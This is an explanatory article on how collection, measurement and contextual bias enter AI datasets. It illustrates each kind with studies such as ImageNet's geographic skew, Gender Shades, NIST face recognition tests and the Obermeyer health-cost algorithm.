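# Collection, measurement and contextual bias in AI data, and why no dataset is free of bias

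## What does it mean to call data biased?

A dataset is biased when it departs systematically from some standard. The standard may be the facts about the people or things the data describe, or a view of how those people ought to fare. Most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Bias in the examples therefore tends to reappear in the output, such as a diagnosis, a credit decision or a paragraph of text. Developers may gather the wrong cases (collection bias) or record the right cases wrongly (measurement bias). Data may also be biased because they accurately record an unequal society (contextual bias).

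### The parts of a dataset

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) uses a loan-approval system as its running example, which can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. Its *dataset* is a table with one row for each past borrower. Most columns hold *features*, the facts used to make the prediction, such as income, occupation and debt history. One column holds the *label*, which records whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches for a rule, called the *model*, that predicts the label from the features with few errors.

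Developers fit the model on one part of the table and test it on rows they held back. Out of 1,000 borrowers, they might use 600 for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the model and 300 for the final test. At every stage they treat the labels as *ground truth*, that is, as correct, so if the same error runs through all the labels, a model that reproduces the error will score well.

The *target population* is everyone the model should be right about, for example every adult in the state. A dataset rarely covers all of them. It also does not record exactly what the lender wants to know. Creditworthiness is a *construct*, something nobody can observe directly, and a credit score is a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. The *base rate* is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true. If 90 of every 100 borrowers in one district repay, and 80 of every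 100 in another, the base rates of repayment are 90% and 80%.

### One word, several meanings

In statistics, bias is systematic error. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Special Publication 1270), Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) contrast it with random error, which balances out on average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy is biased, and averaging many readings won't correct it. Averaging would work if the scale instead strayed two kilograms in either direction at random. The statistical definition of bias does not involve fairness.

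In law and ethics, bias implies unfairness. US courts recognise two forms of discriminatory bias: disparate treatment, where a decision-maker treats someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex, and disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group more than others. Schwartz and colleagues cite a rule of thumb in federal hiring guidelines that treats a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer who hires 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants falls below that threshold, since 21 is 70% of 30. The calculation does not depend on whether any application contained an error. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must show that a disparity is large enough to be of practical significance, as well as unlikely to be due to chance.

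In machine learning, "bias" can also mean *inductive bias*, the assumptions that any learner needs in order to generalise. Suppose the only training examples are borrowers earning $20,000 a year, who all defaulted, and borrowers earning $60,000, who all repaid. A rule that approves everyone above $30,000 fits these examples perfectly, and so does one that approves everyone above $50,000. The two rules disagree about an applicant earning $40,000, and the examples give no reason to prefer either rule. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this argument in 1980, and used "bias" for anything beyond the examples that leads a learner to choose one rule over another, such as a preference for simple rules or prior knowledge of the field. Without any such bias, a learner could only repeat its examples.

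Mitchell's point does not show that complaints about bias in AI are naive. As Waters and Honenberger (2024) note in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, the argument proves that a learner needs some inductive bias but leaves open which one, and at least one of the rules that fit the training examples gets every new case wrong. The need for a preference among rules also does not justify a preference among people. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, illustrate the difference with a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who slips it into a game cheats the other players, who expect a fair die. But students whose teacher has promised better grades for more sixes, by any creative means, may use an identical die without wronging anyone.

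### Bias as a broken symmetry

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, propose that bias in all these senses is deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. Waters and Honenberger find this definition too broad. Every crime deviates from the law, and an athlete who misses the qualifying mark deviates from a performance standard, but few people would call either deviation a bias.

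Waters and Honenberger prefer an idea from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, whose *Bias* (2022) ties bias to symmetry, the requirement to treat like cases alike in whatever respect is relevant. A biased coin breaks the symmetry between heads and tails, a biased referee breaks it between two teams, and a biased admissions office breaks it between equally qualified applicants of different races. Kelly also distinguishes a pejorative sense of the word, which fits the referee, from a neutral one, which fits the coin. Waters and Honenberger apply this to AI, defining bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". They hold that most AI biases break one of three symmetries: between a model and the thing it represents (error bias), between the treatment of different groups (inequality bias), or between the way a system reasons and some ideal way of reasoning (process bias). Breaking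 a symmetry can be right, as when a hospital gives more resources to patients at higher risk instead of equal shares to everyone.

On this account, a claim that data is biased is incomplete without specifying which symmetry is broken, and whether and why that is bad in the setting. For example, a dataset may accurately record repayment rates of 90% and 80% in the two lending districts. Changing both figures to 85% would remove the inequality but make the data false. As long as the base rates differ, no version of the table can be both accurate and equal between districts, so calling it "unbiased" has no definite meaning unless the standard is specified.

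A review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who always punishes the attacker for a collision that the defender caused, and does so to both teams equally. He departs systematically from the rules, so he should count as biased under Kelly's broader formula, yet he seems only incompetent. Kelly generally responds to such cases by saying that he is sharpening a useful concept and may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. The symmetry version handles this case somewhat better because its verdict depends on who is being compared, and the referee treats the two teams alike but treats attackers worse than defenders. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing an innocent sense of the word "bias" at all, and Kelly replied to him in *In Defense of Bias* (2025).

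Whether or not "biased coin" uses a second sense of the word, anyone who calls a dataset biased still needs to say what standard they are using. Researchers have often failed to do so. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a 2020 survey of language technology research, which found that researchers defined "bias" vaguely, applied the term inconsistently and gave too little moral reasoning.

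### Where the three kinds enter

Suresh and Guttag offer a way to identify where bias enters a dataset. Let *X* be the true features of everyone in the target population and *Y* their true labels, as seen by someone who could observe these constructs directly. A sampling step, *s*, selects the cases that enter the dataset. Two recording steps then replace the constructs with proxies. The first, *r*, turns *X* into recorded features *X′*, and the second, *t*, turns *Y* into recorded labels *Y′*.

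(*X*, *Y*) in the population → *s* → (*X*, *Y*) in the sample → *r*, *t* → (*X′*, *Y′*) in the dataset → model

The developers want a rule that maps *X* to *Y* across the population, but they can only learn one that maps *X′* to *Y′* in the sample.

Collection bias lies in *s*, or in how the population was defined before sampling. Data that represent Boston well may not represent Indianapolis well. Measurement bias lies in *r* and *t*. If a company watches one factory more closely than its others, it will log more mistakes there even if the work is just as good. Contextual bias lies in *X* and *Y* themselves, and can occur even when the other steps are faultless. For example, word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words learned from large bodies of text, pick up the gender associations of the society that wrote the text.

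This last possibility counts against a claim in Emory and Grossman, who hold that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, their term for inaccuracies or inefficiencies in the model or data. Suppose that banks refused mortgages in one district for decades and its residents are poorer today as a result. A lender's records of their incomes can be exact to the dollar and still lead to decisions that many people would judge unjust. That judgment depends on a moral standard, which can't be found by inspecting the data alone. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes such a standard in its definition, under which such bias exists when a relevant variable depends on a sensitive characteristic "but in principle it should not".

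The right remedy for bias depends on its source, as two hypothetical cases from Suresh and Guttag show. A medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that it has seen too few examples, so she adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains it. Its performance on women improves. A colleague who is hiring laboratory technicians trains a model on résumés and people's ratings of the candidates, and it marks far fewer women than men as suitable. He tries the same remedy and collects many more résumés from women, but the model's results don't change.

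Her problem was in *s*, while his was in *t*. The raters had marked women below their true suitability, so every résumé he added brought another rating with the same slant, and the model only learned the raters' habits more precisely. Averaging could not remove this error, just as it could not remove the bathroom scale's. Suresh and Guttag point out that anyone who repairs *s* is assuming that *r* and *t* are acceptable, which she did not check. If the hospital's doctors had overlooked many women's heart attacks, her labels would have been wrong as well, and extra records would have helped less.

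The three kinds can occur singly or together. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) describes a simulation with separate controls for each. One set of parameters shifts the underlying variables for a group, another distorts the proxies, and changing the group's share of the sample produces collection bias. With every control at zero, the data count as unbiased. The researchers can tell this because they defined the underlying variables *X* and *Y* themselves, whereas a lender or a hospital has only the proxies *X′* and *Y′*.

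### Rival names and blurred edges

Other researchers classify bias differently. Birhane's entry recounts that in 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into preexisting bias, which is rooted in social institutions and practices; technical bias, which comes from technical constraints; and emergent bias, which arises in use. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish systemic, statistical and human bias. The table compares both schemes with the three kinds. Suresh and Guttag suggest the link between "preexisting" and "historical". The other matches with the 1996 scheme are approximate because Friedman and Nissenbaum were classifying bias in whole computer systems.

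| Kind | Place in the chain | Friedman and Nissenbaum | Suresh and Guttag | Schwartz and colleagues (NIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection bias | Definition of the population, or *s* | No single match; emergent if the users differ from the people the designers had in mind | Representation bias | Statistical and computational: selection and sampling |
| Measurement bias | *r* and *t* | Technical, or preexisting where prejudice shapes the labels | Measurement bias | The same heading as collection bias; annotators' reporting errors fall under human bias |
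| Contextual bias | *X* and *Y* | Preexisting | Historical bias | Systemic: historical, societal, institutional |

The NIST scheme draws attention to institutions and to the people who use a system, which technical work tends to neglect. It is less helpful to someone with a faulty dataset, because it puts representation and measurement under one heading even though the hiring and heart-attack models needed different repairs. Schwartz and colleagues also state, as a working premise and without proof, that an AI system cannot have zero risk of bias.

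The same kind of bias can have several names. Collection bias is also called sampling or selection bias, and contextual bias is also called social, structural, institutional or life bias. *What Does Information Science Offer for Data Science Research?* (2025) lists five types: sampling, availability, methodological, contextual and interpretation bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), written with the European Union's AI Act in mind, uses the three categories in its title. Its label bias category includes both data that mirror society's disparities and doctors' failure to diagnose some patients, so it covers both contextual and measurement bias.

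Measurement and contextual bias overlap partly because social conditions can cause errors in the record. Gavali, Sebastian and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval*, studied the catalogue of a German colonial photograph archive. A named person appears in 22.0% of the records that cataloguers had marked as European and in 3.5% of those marked as African. The Africans in the pictures had names, so the missing names are a measurement fault, but their cause, colonial rule, is contextual. Suresh and Guttag accept that their categories are not mutually exclusive. A workable convention is to classify a bias by its place in the chain. Where the record differs from the fact, the bias is in *r* or *t*, whatever its social cause.

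Bias can also come from sources other than data. Birhane's entry lists the slogan "bias in, bias out" among the field's myths, and four of Suresh and Guttag's seven sources of harm arise after the dataset exists. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. For example, researchers studying the tweets of gang-involved young people in Chicago hired people from the community to read them, and learned that some apparently aggressive lines were a local rapper's lyrics. Learning bias comes from technical choices, such as shrinking a model to save memory, which can reduce its accuracy most on rare cases. Evaluation bias comes from test data that do not resemble the eventual users, so developers do not see the failures. Deployment bias comes from using a model for a job it was not built to do. For example, some US courts have helped set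 the length of sentences with tools designed to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, which fixing the training data would not have prevented.

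## How does the way data is collected bias it?

Suresh and Guttag describe three ways collection can bias a dataset. Developers may define the wrong population, define the right one but find that it contains a group too small to learn from, or sample it unevenly. Another problem is selective labels, where a dataset records an outcome only for people whom an earlier decision let through.

### The wrong population, or too few of some people

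Data can come from the wrong time as well as the wrong place. A careful sample of Boston from thirty years ago does not describe Boston today, and adding records from the same archive would only describe the old city more precisely. The usual test will not reveal this problem because developers take the test data from the same dataset as the training data. A model can therefore pass the test and then fail on the people it is used on.

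A sample can also match its population exactly and still serve some members badly. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, of whom about 5% are pregnant. A representative sample of 1,000 would include about 50 pregnant people. If developers use 600 of those records for training and 300 for the final test, they can expect about 30 pregnant people in the training set and 15 in the test set.

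The learning algorithm searches for the rule with the fewest errors overall, and pregnant people make up only a twentieth of the cases. A rule that raises their error rate by 10 percentage points raises the total by only 0.5 points, so the algorithm will choose it if it also lowers the error rate for everyone else by 0.6 points. The test includes too few pregnant patients to measure this harm reliably. If the model's true error rate for them is 20%, it will make three errors on average in the 15 test cases, but anything from one to six would be unremarkable, so the developers might measure an error rate of 7% or 40%.

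The obvious remedy for having too few cases from a small group is to collect more than its share of the population warrants. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) cites an argument by Chen and colleagues that unfairness caused by small samples should be addressed by collecting more data, not by constraining the model. The enlarged dataset no longer mirrors the population, which is a problem for estimating how common pregnancy is but not for building a model that works for pregnant patients. Equal numbers don't guarantee equal accuracy. The same paper describes a Pew Research Center study in which researchers trained models to identify gender in photographs, using equal numbers of women and men for each model. Every model was still at least somewhat more accurate for one gender.

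### Uneven sampling

Some members of a population are often easier to reach than others. Researchers modeling an infectious disease among all adults may have records only for people who seemed ill enough to be sent for screening. Mild cases are then scarce in the data, even if they are common in the population.

*Bias by Design?* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025) describes several such cases from a Spanish programme on AI for age-related diseases. Most participants lived in cities, because the hospitals were there and rural patients had farther to travel. One study drew its data from a private hospital, whose patients tend to be wealthier or better insured. The Parkinson's study had notably few women aged 80 to 89.

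Uneven sampling can also create patterns that do not exist in the population. The programme's healthy volunteers tended to be younger than its patients, since older people without the disease were hard to find. A model trained on such data may learn to treat age as a sign of disease. It could score well on test data with the same imbalance but wrongly classify healthy 80-year-olds as ill. In the hearing-loss study, the comparison group was also better educated, and better-educated people tend to have quieter workplaces. A model could therefore attribute the effects of a noisy job to something else.

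### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. Its records therefore contain no repayment labels for rejected applicants, and those labels are not missing at random, because the lender chose whom to reject.

Suppose that 200 applicants have identical recorded features. A loan officer also reads their references, which the dataset omits. Ninety of the 100 applicants with good references would repay, as would 50 of the 100 with poor ones. The officer lends only to the first group, so the dataset shows a repayment rate of 90%, while the true rate for all 200 is 70%. A model trained on the data will approve all 200 and predict 20 defaults, but 60 will occur. Testing on held-out data will not reveal the mistake, since every test case is also a loan that the officer approved.

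Let *D* = 1 mean that the lender granted the loan, and let *X* be the applicant's recorded features. The lender can use the data to estimate the chance of repayment given *X* and *D* = 1, but it wants the chance given *X* alone. The two are equal if the lender based its earlier decision only on *X*, or on other information that has no bearing on repayment. Even then, the lender cannot use the data to estimate repayment for kinds of applicants it always turned away.

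### ImageNet and the geography of pictures

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs first released in 2009, became a standard dataset for training image classifiers. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web addresses and surrounding text to work out where its pictures came from. Of the images they could locate, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Open Images, a newer collection of about nine million pictures, was also skewed, with 60% of the images they could locate coming from six countries in North America and Europe.

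To test how this affected classifiers, the researchers asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures from their own communities matching particular labels. The model trained on ImageNet tended to classify their pictures of bridegrooms as chain mail, a kind of armour. A model trained on Open Images was consistently confident about bridegrooms from the United States, but much less so about those from Ethiopia and Pakistan.

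Those country comparisons measure the probability that a model gave to the right label, not how often it was correct. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) measured accuracy by testing six object-recognition systems on photographs of household items from around the world. The systems were about 15 percentage points more accurate on items from the United States than on items from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Accuracy was also about 10% lower for homes with a monthly income below $50 than for homes above $3,500. These gaps are consistent with the geography of the training data, but they do not prove that it caused them. Poorer homes may also be darker or more crowded, which would make the photographs harder to classify.

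Whether ImageNet was badly sampled depends on what it was for. Suresh and Guttag treat all natural images as its target population, and by that standard the sampling was very uneven. Shankar and colleagues judge it less harshly, noting that its creators designed it for specific purposes and that problems may come from later users who adopted it for others. On their account, a developer in Hyderabad should have checked whether the dataset suited their purpose.

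Much larger datasets have not removed the skew. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) examined images of 20 common subjects, such as houses and flags, in three widely used collections of web images with English captions. A language model extracted place names from the captions, which were then matched to countries. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the located images, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (ρ = 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match). South America's share was much higher, at 26.4%, among images with Spanish captions. The method cannot place images whose captions mention no location, so these figures may not hold for the rest of the data.

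### Gender Shades

Collection bias in test data can hide a product's failures. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two sets of photographs that researchers used to evaluate face analysis. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the first, IJB-A, and 86.2% of the second, Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4%, so a system could fail on most darker-skinned women and still score well overall.

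Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations near opposite ends of the skin-colour range. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. They then ran the portraits through three commercial products that classified faces as male or female. The table gives the error rates.

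| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

These differences are hard to see in overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. Results by sex alone or skin type alone would also have understated the problem, since Face++ classified darker-skinned men almost perfectly.

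The African portraits varied more in pose and lighting than the European ones, so poor photographs might have explained the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's errors in this set were on darker-skinned women. The cause is less certain, because the vendors did not say in their documentation what training data they had used. The researchers suggest that darker skin may be associated with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in that data.

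All three companies released new versions within seven months of the original audit. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The companies did not have the test portraits, so they could not have trained their products on them. Two companies that the first audit had not covered did much worse, with Amazon's product misclassifying 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%. *Gender Shades* had publicly named the companies it audited, and the contrast suggests that this pressure contributed to the improvements. Similarly, *Saving Face* (2020) found that Clarifai, which earlier public audits of gender classification had not covered, showed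 notably larger disparities than its competitors.

### Face recognition today

These results are now dated, and they concern guessing a person's gender. Face recognition is a different task, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. It scores how similar they are and reports a match if the score reaches a set threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

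The US standards institute NIST continuously tests face recognition algorithms. Its 2019 report found differences in error rates between demographic groups in many but not all algorithms, and these differences were much larger for false positives than for false negatives. According to *FRTE Demographics*, the results page for NIST's current programme, false negatives depend heavily on the photograph, for example when poor lighting underexposes dark skin. False positives occur even with good photographs, and can differ between groups when the training images under-represent one of them. Of these two causes, only under-representation is collection bias in the training data.

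The differences can still be very large. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, covers searches for a face in a database of about 350,000 people. In its examples, the false-positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for European women, and the rate for West African women is about 19 times. In another example, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women, so a large disparity is not inevitable. Group size can explain little of these gaps. NIST warns that a larger group offers more chances of a false match, but the database holds only 3.4 times as many East Asian as Eastern European women, and fewer West African women than either. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences also persisted in NIST's latest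 tests of one-to-one matching.

British police data show how much the threshold matters. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the tool that police use to search custody photographs, the false-positive rates were 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that analysts measured these rates at a lower setting, and that false positives were particularly common for Black women. The laboratory's 2023 tests of a different system, which London's police use on live video, found no statistically significant variation by race, age or gender at a threshold of 0.6 or above, according to MCTD, a research centre in Cambridge.

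Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces had complained that a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects, which gave them a reason to prefer the less accurate one. The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm for the custody database. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* carries its statement that independent testing had found no statistically significant bias and that further tests would follow in early 2026.

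### Guessing which dataset an image came from

Audits of particular groups can reveal only the gaps that someone thought to look for. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros devised a more general test in 2011. They trained a classifier to identify which of several datasets an image came from, where each dataset was supposedly a broad sample of the visual world.

If the datasets were random samples of the same population, the classifier could do no better than chance on new images. With three datasets of equal size, it would be right a third of the time. A higher score shows that the datasets differ systematically, and the score also gives a minimum for how much. With two equally large datasets, accuracy of 80% on new images implies that some kind of image is at least 60 percentage points more common in one than in the other. (In general the difference is at least 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the accuracy.)

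In 2025, Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He returned to the test of whether a classifier can tell which dataset an image came from, using larger datasets and modern neural networks. Classifiers could still do so very reliably, despite years of effort to build more diverse collections. So at most one of the datasets can be a faithful sample of images in general, and perhaps none is. The test does not identify which one is closest. It also does not prove that the differences matter for any particular use, since a classifier might rely on something trivial such as image compression. Torralba and Efros had stronger evidence that the differences matter, because they found that models trained on one dataset often did worse on another meant for the same task. Lao (2026) reviews this work in *Position*.

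Some of the differences arise before anyone assembles a dataset. Lao shows the top results of an ordinary image search for "tiger" and "cup". The tigers are mostly centred and in standard poses, and the cups often have their handles on the right. People choose what to photograph and upload, and the images a program gathers from the web reflect those choices.

### Why a known chance of selection helps

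Collection bias is the easiest of the three kinds to address, because the standard is factual and statisticians have a method for meeting it. If researchers can define a population and select its members at random with known probabilities, they can estimate its characteristics without bias, even from a sample that does not resemble it.

Suppose a district has 9,000 urban and 1,000 rural adults, and 10% of the urban residents and 20% of the rural ones have some illness. The true overall rate is 11%. Researchers who want enough rural cases select 450 urban residents, each with a 5% chance of being chosen, and 250 rural residents, each with a 25% chance. If they find 45 urban and 50 rural cases, the raw rate is 95 out of 700, or 13.6%, which is too high. Because each urban participant represents 20 people and each rural participant represents four, the weighted total is 45 × 20 + 50 × 4 = 1,100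 cases among 10,000 people, or 11%.

The general formula divides each observation *y* by that person's probability of selection *π*, adds up the results and divides by the population size *N*:

estimated average = (1/*N*) × Σ (*y*/*π*)

It works because a person with selection probability *π* contributes *y*/*π* when selected and nothing otherwise, so their average contribution is exactly *y*. "Unbiased" here means correct on average over repeated samples. A single sample can still be some way off, especially if a few people with very small selection probabilities represent thousands of others. The method also lets researchers over-sample a small group without distorting the overall estimate, which helps with the problem of the pregnant patients.

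Few AI datasets meet the conditions for correcting selection bias by weighting. Every member of the population needs some chance of selection, because no weight can restore people whose chance was zero, such as those missing from the list that researchers sampled from. A lender could meet this condition by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, but it would have to accept the extra defaults. Developers also need to know the probabilities of selection. Nobody knows the chance that a given street in Lagos will appear in a photograph that someone uploads with an English caption where a web crawler can find it. Developers who reweight such data have to estimate the probabilities, and their results depend on those estimates.

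Even a well-designed sample can be biased if people decline to take part or leave early. The Spanish researchers had to shorten some of their protocols because participants found them too demanding. Populations also change after sampling ends. Random selection determines who enters the dataset, but it doesn't ensure that the labels are correct.

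## How does the way things are measured bias data?

A perfectly drawn sample can still contain inaccurate records. Suresh and Guttag describe three ways measurement can go wrong: a proxy may oversimplify the concept it stands for, the method of measurement may differ between groups, or the same method may be more accurate for some groups than for others.

### How a proxy fails

Fraud requires intent, and a claim form does not record the claimant's intent. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how the UK's Department for Work and Pensions trained a fraud-detection model on a simpler label, whether a claim contained an inaccuracy. That label puts a claimant who misread a question in the same class as one who lied. Investigators later found that the model's errors varied systematically with characteristics including age and disability.

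Teacher ratings oversimplify in a similar way. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) examines EVAAS, a system widely used in US schools that treats changes in pupils' test scores as a proxy for a teacher's effectiveness. It assumes that, apart from random error, a pupil's score depends only on their current and previous teachers. If several pupils in one class are having trouble at home, the progress they lose can count against their teacher.

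Measurement can bias data when the method differs between groups, as in the earlier example of a company that watches one factory more closely than its others. But even a uniform method can be less accurate for some people. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British benefits system that calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid within a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could have both payments fall in the same window and appear to earn £2,000 a month. The calculation's accuracy therefore depended on when a claimant's employer paid them.

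### Random error blurs, group error tilts

Averaging removes random error, but not error that differs between groups. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by a larger amount. Averaging the heights on these profiles would therefore exaggerate the difference between men and women, no matter how many profiles were included.

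The same reasoning applies to labels. Let *Y* be the true value, *Y′* the recorded one and *e* the error, so that *Y′* = *Y* + *e*. A model trained on *Y′* learns its average for people with features *X* in group *g*:

average of *Y′* given *X*, *g* = average of *Y* given *X*, *g* + average of *e* given *X*, *g*

If the error averages zero for everyone, the last term disappears. The model is then aiming at the right target, although it needs more examples to find it. If the error averages *b*₁ in one group and *b*₂ in another, the model will misjudge the difference between the groups by *b*₁ − *b*₂, and more data will not help. (An error that is the same for everyone moves all the predictions but leaves their order unchanged.)

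Random mistakes in yes-or-no labels pull every rate towards 50%. Suppose 20% of one group and 30% of another have an illness, and clerks enter the wrong answer for a random tenth of all patients. The recorded rates will be 26% and 34%. The gap narrows, but the second group still looks sicker. Now suppose the clerks make no mistakes, but doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in the first group and only half of those in the second. The recorded rates become 18% and 15%, and a model trained on these labels will rank the healthier group as the sicker one.

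Random error can be unfair if one group's data has more of it. A lender whose income records are noisier for self-employed applicants will predict those applicants' repayment less accurately, even if the errors cancel out on average.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or political ideology. Jacobs and Wallach argue that AI developers should borrow two standards from social science. *Reliability* means that repeating a measurement gives a similar result. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy is reliable but not valid.

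Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts, several of which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises. A measure has content validity if it covers all the relevant aspects of the construct, convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct, predictive validity if it predicts related observable outcomes, and discriminant validity if it does not also measure something else. Pupils' test scores could agree well with head teachers' opinions of their staff and still lack discriminant validity, if both also reflected family wealth. Validity is a matter of degree and depends on how the measure is used, so a measure can be good enough for one decision and not for another.

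Coston turns discriminant validity into a statistical test. The developer names one or more outcomes that the model may properly predict, such as an applicant's later grades, and one that it should not, such as race. The test calibrates the model's scores separately for each outcome, so that differences in how common the outcomes are do not decide the result. It then compares the average prediction errors, or losses. If *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the permitted outcomes and *Ỹ* is the forbidden one, the model has the property being tested for when

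expected loss on *Ỹ* > expected loss on *Y*ⱼ, for every *j*

Coston designed the test so that a model without discriminant validity will rarely pass. Passing is therefore evidence of validity, but failing is inconclusive because there may have been too little data. In a university admissions example, the test established discriminant validity for gender but not for race.

The test can detect only problems the developer has thought to name. It also works only if the permitted outcomes are reasonable. For example, if prejudiced teachers award the grades, a model could predict those grades much better than it predicts race and still treat some applicants unfairly.

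### Health spending as a measure of health need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who should get them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million Americans a year.

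Unlike most outsiders, the researchers could see the algorithm's inputs, what it was built to predict, its scores and the patients' later outcomes. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical costs in the following year. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of health need. It automatically identified patients in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

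The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker, so the difference was not due only to how doctors had entered diagnoses.

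The problem was the label, which used cost to stand in for health. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. They all had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to a lack of trust in doctors. Comparing average spending would have hidden the problem, because Black patients in the sample cost more on average than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540), though not by as much as their worse health would imply.

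National data also show racial gaps in healthcare spending that differences in health do not fully explain. In *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts*, Ou, He and colleagues (2026) used surveys from 2009 and 2016 to estimate how far these gaps would shrink if groups had the same distribution of income, education, insurance, health behaviours and health status. Some of the gap remained, especially in comparisons with white Americans. The remainder could reflect discrimination or other factors that the surveys did not measure.

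The most quoted result from the Obermeyer study comes from a simulation in which correcting the bias raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers repeatedly replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The result shows how large the disparity was, but no real model produced it.

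To test the effect of changing the label, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
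| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding ill ones, which is preferable if the programme exists to treat illness but less clearly so if it exists to save money. The manufacturer had a reasonable case for predicting costs, since reducing them was one of the programme's goals.

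Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index combining health and cost, and changed nothing else about the model, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

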